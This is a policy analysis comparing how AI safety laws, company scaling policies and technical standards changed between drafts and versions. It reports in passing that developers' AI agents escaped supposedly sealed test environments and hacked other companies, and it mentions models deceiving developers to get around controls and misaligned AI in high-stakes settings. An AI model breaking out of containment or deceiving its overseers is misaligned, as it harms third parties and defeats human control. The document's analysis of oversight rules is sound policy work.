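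Legislators apparently dropped an annual independent audit and a section protecting whistleblowers before passing the bill in June 2025, since neither is in the text that Hochul signed. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* says that the March 2026 amendments removed both, and audits are sometimes listed elsewhere among the provisions lost then, but that seems to be a mistake. Other wording had also weakened by the time the bill passed. One draft from the New York State Senate required the safety protocol to "specify" reasonable protections, while the version that passed required it only to "describe" them. Another Senate draft asked for compliance requirements stated with "sufficient detail and specificity", a phrase missing from the law.

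The amended law narrowed what developers must report, though its new deadlines make this easy to miss. Under the original law, a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or the escape of its weights, counted as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law adopts California's definition, under which loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several cases in which developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. A developer would probably have had to report such a break-out under the original law, but may not have to under the amended one if nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer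 to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The effect of replacing the safety protocol with a framework is harder to judge. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the framework as more prescriptive about governance and safeguards, and the framework does cover more topics. But the protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk if the developer implemented them successfully, and a court could have found those protections inadequate. The framework has to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, with no stated requirement that the result be adequate.

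Suppose a developer releases a model after tests show that it gives substantial help with making a nerve agent, though the result falls below the threshold in the developer's framework. Under the original law, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the deployment because the risk was unreasonable. Under the amended duties, the state would need to show something like a missing report, a misleading statement or a departure from the developer's own framework. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) valued New York's original duties because they would give recourse against companies that fail to protect the public.

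How much recourse the original law offered is uncertain, because it did not define "unreasonable" and no court ever applied the ban. The attorney general would have had to persuade a judge, perhaps before any harm had occurred, that a company's experts had misjudged a risk that few outsiders could assess. A narrower duty whose breach is easier to prove may be enforced more often, but against different conduct, such as failing to publish a report.

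### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 AI act combined an evaluative standard with a list of procedures. It dealt with discrimination in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care, and it required companies that developed or used AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The act specified much of what reasonable care involved, and a company that followed its requirements could claim a presumption that it had taken such care. The presumption was rebuttable, so a court could still find that the procedures had not been enough.

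Colorado has since dropped the duty of care. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repeals and replaces the 2024 act from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The old law had never taken effect because legislators had postponed it. According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), the new law also drops the requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reporting discrimination to the attorney general. Colorado therefore removed the evaluative standard along with much of the paperwork about risk, which doesn't fit the idea that procedures simply replace stricter duties.

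Colorado's new law mostly keeps requirements for disclosure, record-keeping and consumer rights, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says the new law reaches more financial and healthcare organisations than the old one, though Ropes & Gray notes important exceptions for health care. Companies also cannot use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims to someone else. Goodwin expects businesses to keep using the governance frameworks that the old law required, to show reasonable care if they face legal claims.

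PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes a more favourable view, describing a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. This fairly describes the law's scope, which now depends on whether an automated tool materially influences an important decision about a person, but the law does not impose a duty over the outcomes themselves. A rejected job applicant may receive a better explanation under the new law, but Colorado's AI statute no longer requires the employer to take reasonable care to protect her from algorithmic discrimination. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

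### Lobbying, uniform laws and the reasons politicians gave

Legislators in all three states changed the wording and the duties in the same amendments or replacement laws. No state adopted milder wording first and then saw its duties shrink. This points towards a common cause, but it doesn't rule out a later effect of wording, since the narrowing account is largely about what courts and companies do with a law once it is in force.

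In California, the committee attributed the cuts to opponents' concerns, which is direct evidence of lobbying. Newsom objected instead that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it imposed strict standards on even basic uses of those models. He wanted regulation to take account of where people used AI and to rest on better evidence. He also said that safety protocols must be adopted and that bad actors should face severe consequences. SB 53 addresses his complaint about strictness, but it still applies only to very large models, and its heaviest duties also depend on revenue.

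After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Its emphasis on transparency explains why Wiener rebuilt his bill around disclosure as SB 53, which he presented as proof that "safety does not stifle success". But the experts also valued independent evaluation and cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, so their report cannot explain why legislators dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold. Some industry groups also objected to that threshold, with the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations arguing that small companies could build dangerous models too.

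The same trade associations still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before penalties applied. The wording may have helped to narrow the duty further here. When a law mostly requires publishing and reporting, companies can describe a breach as a clerical mistake, which makes a large fine look unfair, but they could hardly have described releasing an unreasonably dangerous model that way. The associations would probably have wanted lower fines under either law, though, and the version the committee analysed did not include the correction period.

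Hochul justified the changes in New York on grounds of clarity. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she said the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her reason fits the specification account and explains the detailed list of topics for the framework, but it does not explain the loss of the deployment ban very well. If "unreasonable risk" was too vague, legislators could have defined it, named the tests a model had to pass or let the new regulator do so, instead of deleting the ban.

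Her other aim was to match California. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's text or veto it. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, negotiated a compromise that adopted much of that text but kept several of New York's own provisions. Uniform laws help developers, who can write one framework for both states, and perhaps regulators, who can compare the results. But a state that legislates second can get these benefits only by copying the first state's law, even if that law is weaker.

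This also gave SB 53's opponents in California influence over New York's law, whether or not they lobbied there. The $500 million revenue threshold and the injury condition for stolen weights were both added to SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, and both are now in the RAISE Act. Despite the wish for uniformity, New York kept its 72-hour deadline where California allows 15 days, set higher fines for repeat violations and created a stronger regulator. It could also have kept the deployment ban, so dropping it was a political choice.

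The federal government pushed in the same direction. President Trump's order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created a task force to challenge state AI laws. A White House official told Spangler in September 2026 that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. Colorado faced this order, a lawsuit and criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Polis signed the 2024 act despite "reservations". In his statement at the time, he worried that differing state laws would hold back innovation. He later convened a working group whose proposal legislators adopted almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

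Lobbying in Colorado continued after the new law passed, because the attorney general still had to write rules to implement it. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked for companies to have at least a year to comply after the final rules, a grace period, or staged deadlines. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, also objected that the attorney general's offer to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was too vague. The Chamber wanted it written into the rules, along with a chance to correct mistakes. It sought more specific wording to limit enforcement, which shows that specific rules can help companies defend themselves as well as help regulators prove a breach.

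In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that requires large AI companies to undergo independent audits every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). California's legislators had dropped that duty from their own law. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled on those of California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker said the state was acting because Congress and the president would not, and he blamed special interests. A legislature can evidently adopt the procedural wording of California's SB 53 and add a heavier duty.

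After the break-outs by AI agents, Hochul said New York could look into requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch". Spangler reports that Newsom's recent proposals include one. Two years before those proposals, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely.

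## Company safety policies compared across versions

A company can change its own safety policy without a legislature's approval. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since publishing it in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The word "Responsible" has stayed in the policy's title, but Anthropic dropped its best-known promise in February 2026. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

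### Anthropic's promises from 2023 to 2025

The early versions of Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. They required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". This is close to a conditional ban. Its standard, "acceptable", is evaluative, and Anthropic itself applied it.

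A footnote contained an exception. As Williams and Freund explain, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

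The first version also had precise procedural rules, and Anthropic found that it had broken some of them. Its review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026) lists a round of tests that finished three days after the three-month deadline, tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and tests that were not designed to provide a required safety margin. Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the margin with informal estimates.

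This partly supports the specification account. Checking the dates was enough to show that Anthropic had missed the deadline, whereas a breach of "acceptable levels" would have been much harder to establish. But Anthropic both wrote the rules and found the breaches, and it responded partly by relaxing the rules. That may have been the right decision, since Anthropic said the short deadline had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones.

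The 2024 revision also suggests that managerial language does not always bring more detailed rules. The announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, said the company had drawn on "risk management practices" from other high-consequence industries, but the new text prescribed fewer steps. It replaced detailed lists of safeguards with general standards that Anthropic called "more outcome-focused", and left the company more room to decide what met them.

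Version 2.2, in May 2025, changed a single footnote, which reduced the range of attackers Anthropic had to defend its models against. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that people who wanted to misuse a model were more likely to trick it into helping them than to steal it. Eight days after the change, it applied the ASL-3 standards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

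### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the conditional ban with promises of different strengths, which are easiest to tell apart by their verbs. Anthropic "will maintain or improve" its existing ASL-3 protections. A frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic "will strive to advance" but says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The company publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose aims are "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

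The five questions give these answers for the last version before the rewrite and the current one, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What does it forbid or require? | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Keep existing protections; publish Risk Reports and a Roadmap; delay models in two stated scenarios |
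| Whom does it bind? | Anthropic | Anthropic; the industry-wide recommendations bind nobody |
| Where is the threshold? | Risks "below acceptable levels" | Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Who judges? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and a trust if the case rests heavily on what competitors do |
| What follows a breach? | Internal investigation and bad publicity | Internal investigation and bad publicity |

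The trust is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

Williams and Freund point out that the old policy would have required protection against theft by state-level attackers for more advanced models, while the new one includes it only among its recommendations. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It added a promise to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable. The rewrite weakened Anthropic's commitments for future models, which would be more dangerous.

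Anthropic raised its threshold for AI research ability just as its models were approaching it. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" showing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and dropped the duty to write an affirmative case. The difficulty of applying the old test was a defensible reason to replace it, and Anthropic had already published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 without the policy requiring one.

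In November 2026 Anthropic said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Under version 3.4 of its safety policy, meeting the threshold calls for ambitious security research, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development, alignment tests and Risk Reports, but does not by itself call for a pause.

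### The collective-action argument

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argues in version 3.4 that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and responsible developers could no longer do safety research. This changes the meaning of "responsible" somewhat, since scaling responsibly meant stopping when safeguards lagged in 2023 but by 2026 could mean continuing in order to keep up with other developers.

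The argument is incomplete because the old policy already had an exception for almost exactly this situation, and Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund respond that a company relying on such an exception has an incentive to claim that its own models add little risk, even when they add a lot. They add that the old thresholds discouraged Anthropic from admitting that it had crossed one, because crossing it would trigger burdensome safeguards or a pause. They think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice.

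The rewrite made the exception easier to see and also reversed the effect of uncertainty about competitors, which now counts against a required delay. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two scenarios. In the first, it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has "strong evidence" that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk.

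The 2024 and 2026 wordings differ when Anthropic has a highly capable model with inadequate safeguards and doesn't know how far a rival has got or how well the rival protects its models. The 2024 wording would have required Anthropic to wait, because it couldn't say that the rival was passing a threshold without protections. Under the 2026 wording it may go ahead, because it lacks the evidence that would require a delay. Rivals keep most of this information secret, and Anthropic accepts that it often won't know enough to tell whether a scenario applies, so the promised delays may seldom happen.

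Williams and Freund describe their first reaction as "rather negative". They worried most that Anthropic would become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They became more positive after looking at the new reports and goals, and also because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to actually pause. They also say that if the problem is collective action, as the company argues, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They list promises it could have kept without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum budget for safety work or board approval before it deploys very capable models.

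### A delay that Anthropic chose

In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it might pause even when its policy did not require it to. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is accurate because any company is free to delay its own products.

Anthropic used that freedom in November. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was meant to protect the models' weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Constantin adds that the company had stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that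 advances the frontier before using it for research meant to improve later models.

The delay is evidence against the assumption that a company does less once it has promised less. It also weakens the strongest version of the competition argument, because Anthropic found that it could withstand a stop of at least six weeks, a gap that Amodei called "very substantial" in a race this close. However, a six-week stop is much easier to withstand than a pause of unknown length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and instead wants legal limits on how fast AI can improve AI.

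A promise matters most when a company would rather not keep it, but Anthropic chose both the reason for this delay and its length. Under the old wording, critics could have asked whether risks would be at acceptable levels by January, whereas now they can only ask whether Anthropic is satisfied with its progress, which is its condition for ending the delay. Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time, but version 3.4 does not contain the 14-day wait.

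### Public goals and Risk Reports

Some of the Roadmap's goals, though labelled "not hard commitments", are more specific than the promise they accompany. One was to build an internal method that found "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said how it would compare the method with the bug bounty. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October 2026, almost three months early.

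This goal required a result that Anthropic could have failed to achieve. Two goals it had completed by April were much easier to meet, since they required it to launch some security research projects and write an internal report on data retention. Anthropic chose each goal and decided whether it had met it, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework".

Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally. They must explain why the company thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses ordinary words for its ratings, describing severe, hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does as "very unlikely", and prevention of the resulting catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely". Outsiders can dispute these ratings, which they couldn't do when the company decided privately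 that a risk was acceptable.

In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". This comes very close to turning a duty about conduct into a duty to disclose, because the company could drop a safeguard and keep its promise by reporting the change later. The next sentence limits this slightly by saying that Anthropic "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The policy also requires a yearly outside review, which covers procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes".

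### New names and moved thresholds

Some of the later edits changed only the vocabulary. Version 3.0 had a category called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", which version 3.4 calls "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The definition is the same word for word, so Anthropic has the same obligations as before.

Anthropic kept the name of its category for new biological and chemical weapons but changed the threshold. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold by significantly helping moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In version 3.4, the model has to do work for which a well-funded team would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which is harder to meet. But the weapons now only need to be capable of damage comparable to COVID-19, so the category also covers attacks that the earlier wording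 left out. It is hard to say which version is stricter, though Anthropic said the edit tracked the threat better.

### The voluntary policy and the compliance framework

Anthropic publishes a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties under California's SB 53 and other laws. Anthropic announced it shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and said that the voluntary policy would still describe what it considered best practice, even where that differed from the law. Version 3.4 of the voluntary policy adds that having a separate document keeps the policy focused on the worst risks, instead of expanding it to cover every legal obligation.

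The voluntary policy and SB 53 define "catastrophic risk" differently. The policy gives the term its "plain meaning", the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". SB 53 covers certain kinds of incident, including some cyberattacks, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The policy's definition sounds graver but covers fewer events. For example, if an AI system carried out a cyberattack by itself and did $2 billion of damage to a hospital chain, that would be a catastrophe under the statute but probably not under the policy.

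The two documents also differ in the risks they address. Anthropic says the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, and loss of control. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy had removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. They suggest that Anthropic may no longer think these are likely to cause a catastrophe as it defines the term.

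Under SB 53, California can fine Anthropic for departing from its compliance framework. Because the voluntary policy is a separate document, breaking a promise in it would probably not lead to a fine unless the company had also misled the public about it. Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that developers' commitments to transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later", but the law never covered the promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped less than two months after the law took effect.

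### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the danger, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees although it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) describes signatories who rarely agree about AI, from safety researchers to people who want it built as fast as possible. Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher from the European expert group, also signed.

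The Center names the February rewrite as its example of a weakened pledge. The pledge did get weaker, but the Center's word "quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic announced the new version and explained its reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but admitted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

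Many people did get that impression. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes Sarah Myers West, a co-director of the institute, who understood the old policy to mean that if Anthropic couldn't control its tools "they would stop building them". After the rewrite, Anthropic still cited the policy in its defence when a departing researcher accused it in September 2026 of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes the policy as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards, but by then it required Anthropic to slow down only in the two scenarios.

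Heidy Khlaaf, also of AI Now, says in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She argues that since its first policy the company has concentrated on future catastrophes and given too little attention to present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors, so restoring the pause would not satisfy her.

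The statement also doesn't define a "safe AI company". The signatories object to what Anthropic is trying to build, so they could still be right even if the company followed its policy fully. They are making a moral judgement that no auditor could check, although some of the facts behind it are easy to check.

Since nobody outside the company can fine it for breaking a voluntary policy, bad publicity is the main penalty. Williams and Freund had valued the old pause commitment because it made a reckless release more damaging to the company's reputation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, but that the share sale still raised over $81 billion, a record. Investors were not much deterred, but the effect on Anthropic's staff and on lawmakers may be larger and slower to appear.

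### Google's AI Principles in 2018 and 2025

Google published its first AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications for which Google "will not design or deploy AI". These included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training, and it never specified which surveillance norms it meant. But a weapons project would have broken the pledge even if it had passed every review.

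The February 2025 version has no such list. Under "Responsible development and deployment", its verbs are mostly participles, such as "implementing" human oversight and due diligence and "employing" rigorous testing and safeguards. It still mentions human rights and international law, but as something oversight should align with rather than a reason to refuse a project. Google kept one test almost unchanged. In 2018 it would proceed with a technology that posed a material risk of harm only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, and the 2025 text uses the same phrase.

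Google therefore replaced several bans with procedural duties while keeping much of its moral vocabulary and adding "social responsibility". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition over AI as the reason for the change and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Like Anthropic's argument a year later, their explanation attributes the change to circumstances outside the policy's wording.

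### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a trial version in December 2023. The company scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after applying safeguards, and only models scoring medium or below "can be deployed". Under the second version, of April 2025, OpenAI instead assesses whether a model has reached a high level of capability. If it has, OpenAI can deploy it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Both versions make deployment depend on OpenAI's own judgment of the risk that remains after safeguards. The revision mostly changed the method of assessment, although the word "sufficiently" gives the company some latitude.

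Two other edits did change what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework and said it would handle it through other policies. It also allowed itself to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are stricter than the old footnote in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI kept an instruction to "halt" development of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

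Google DeepMind changed how its Frontier Safety Framework describes the company's response if a model reaches a warning threshold before the safeguards are ready. In the first version, of May 2024, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or else take additional precautions such as more precise tests. In the second version, of February 2025, the response "may involve" putting them on hold. The subject, procedure and tone are nearly the same, but "may" leaves the company free to do something else.

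The second version, from February 2025, also describes some safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively" and warns that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others do the same. A year later, Anthropic made this distinction between industry-wide recommendations and a company's own commitments central to its policy. The February 2025 version did make one requirement firmer. If a model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, a company governance body must judge the written case for its safety adequate before general release.

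In September 2025, the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added harmful manipulation as a risk category, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The new version also extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

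## Current standards and laws compared clause by clause

A standard or law applies the same wording to many companies, unlike a company's own policy. Most of these texts put moral terms such as "trustworthy" in a definition or statement of purpose and the duty in a separate operative clause, so a text can have a demanding definition but require little.

### What each text defines and what it requires

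NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework describes a safe AI system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Its clause on safety testing is less strict, calling for evidence that the system is safe and that its residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, "does not exceed the risk tolerance", which each organisation sets for itself. The framework also says development and deployment should stop if the risks are unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already occurring, but nobody can enforce this.

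ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". A loan applicant may expect the lender to treat her decently, but under this definition her expectation counts only if someone can check whether it was met. The definition imposes no duties by itself, and it includes no rule for choosing between her expectations and those of the lender's shareholders.

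ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, uses "responsibly" without defining it. An organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and its designated managers must approve the risks that remain. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which covers a lost contract as well as an injured patient. The EU AI Act defines risk more narrowly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC 42001 separately requires organisations to assess the consequences of their systems for individuals and society.

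IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out how to address ethical concerns while designing a system. Roughly, it treats a system as ethical if the system supports positive values or reduces negative ones.

The AI Act uses the word "trustworthy" in its statement of purpose, but its list of definitions does not include the word. For high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, Article 9 requires risk management. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping and other matters. The system must include an "accountability framework", but this only has to state which managers and staff are responsible for what.

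The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for these models. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. The chapter does not define "safe" in general, but it includes criteria for when a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, based partly on benchmark scores.

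| Text | Meaning of its moral word | Who must do what | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Safe: does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Organisations that adopt it should show that the system is safe | The organisation's risk tolerance | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Trustworthy: able to meet stakeholders' expectations verifiably | No duty | None | Nobody |
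| ISO/IEC 42001 | "Responsibly" has no definition | The organisation "shall" set risk criteria and treat risks | The organisation's criteria | Managers it designates; an auditor checks the system |
| IEEE 7000 | Ethical: supports positive values or reduces negative ones | The organisation "shall" identify values and turn them into requirements | No fixed level for any value | The organisation, after consulting stakeholders |
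| AI Act, Article 9 | "Trustworthy" has no definition | Providers must run a risk management system and reduce risks | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | The provider first, then regulators and courts |
| AI Act, Article 17 | As above | Providers "shall" put a quality management system in place | A system that "ensures compliance" with the Act | The provider first, then regulators and courts |
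| EU code, safety chapter | "Similarly safe or safer": a comparison with an earlier model | Signatories "will only proceed" if systemic risks are acceptable | Criteria the signatory sets, with a safety margin | The signatory; the EU's AI Office oversees it |

In all the texts with a risk threshold, the organisation that builds or uses the AI makes the first judgement, and often sets the threshold too. The texts differ mainly in whether anyone can overrule that judgement. The AI Act lets a regulator reject a provider's judgement, while the NIST framework gives no one outside the organisation that power.

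Some clauses do not say who makes the decision. NIST's framework says that "a determination is made" about whether a project should proceed. Article 9 of the EU AI Act says that residual risk "is judged" acceptable, and a separate article makes clear that providers are responsible for compliance.

Signatories to the code of practice promise to develop, release or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, a commitment that has become rarer in companies' own policies. Anthropic, which signed the code in 2025, dropped a similar promise from its voluntary policy in February 2026. The code's promise is only as strict as the criteria for acceptable risk, which each signatory writes itself and must explain to the AI Office.

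### How far a provider must reduce risk

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Legislators agreed on this wording after disputing how much risk reduction is enough. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares the competing drafts as they stood shortly before the final negotiations.

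The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase comes from EU law on medical devices, but the proposal omitted that law's qualification that manufacturers don't have to reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. For instance, a surgical tool that cuts with electricity would be safer at very low power but would no longer work.

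The Commission had already tried a strict reading of the phrase for medical devices. In 2010 it objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider cost, and the standards body ISO later clarified that in Europe there was no "room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices then reported that they didn't know "where to stop reducing risk". One trade press article advised companies that wanted to consider costs to "create a separate document". Assessors came to accept "state of the art" safeguards as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible, although Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this amounts to little more than current good practice.

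If companies followed that advice, they were decoupling in a familiar way, with a strict rule on paper and a cost calculation in a separate file. But the evidence comes from trade bodies and consultants, and it doesn't show whether the strict rule made devices safer.

The European Parliament preferred to require that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". In negligence law, what is reasonable depends on how likely and severe the harm is, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent many deaths but make cars almost useless. A stricter version from English law, "as low as reasonably practicable", lets a company refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

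An invented case shows how much depends on the test. A hospital's AI system decides which patients to see first, and it misses eight emergencies a year. Its provider could take three precautions:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Missed emergencies prevented | Cost for each one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the system on better data | €200,000 | 4 | €50,000 |
| Pay nurses to recheck low-priority patients | €2 million | 2 | €1 million |
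| Build and run a second, independent system | €30 million | 1 | €30 million |

If the provider must reduce risk as far as possible, whatever the cost, it must take all three measures, and one missed emergency a year remains. If it instead compares costs with benefits and values preventing a missed emergency at €500,000, it only retrains the system, and four remain. Under the "grossly disproportionate" test, with the limit at three times the benefit, it also pays for the nurses, and two remain.

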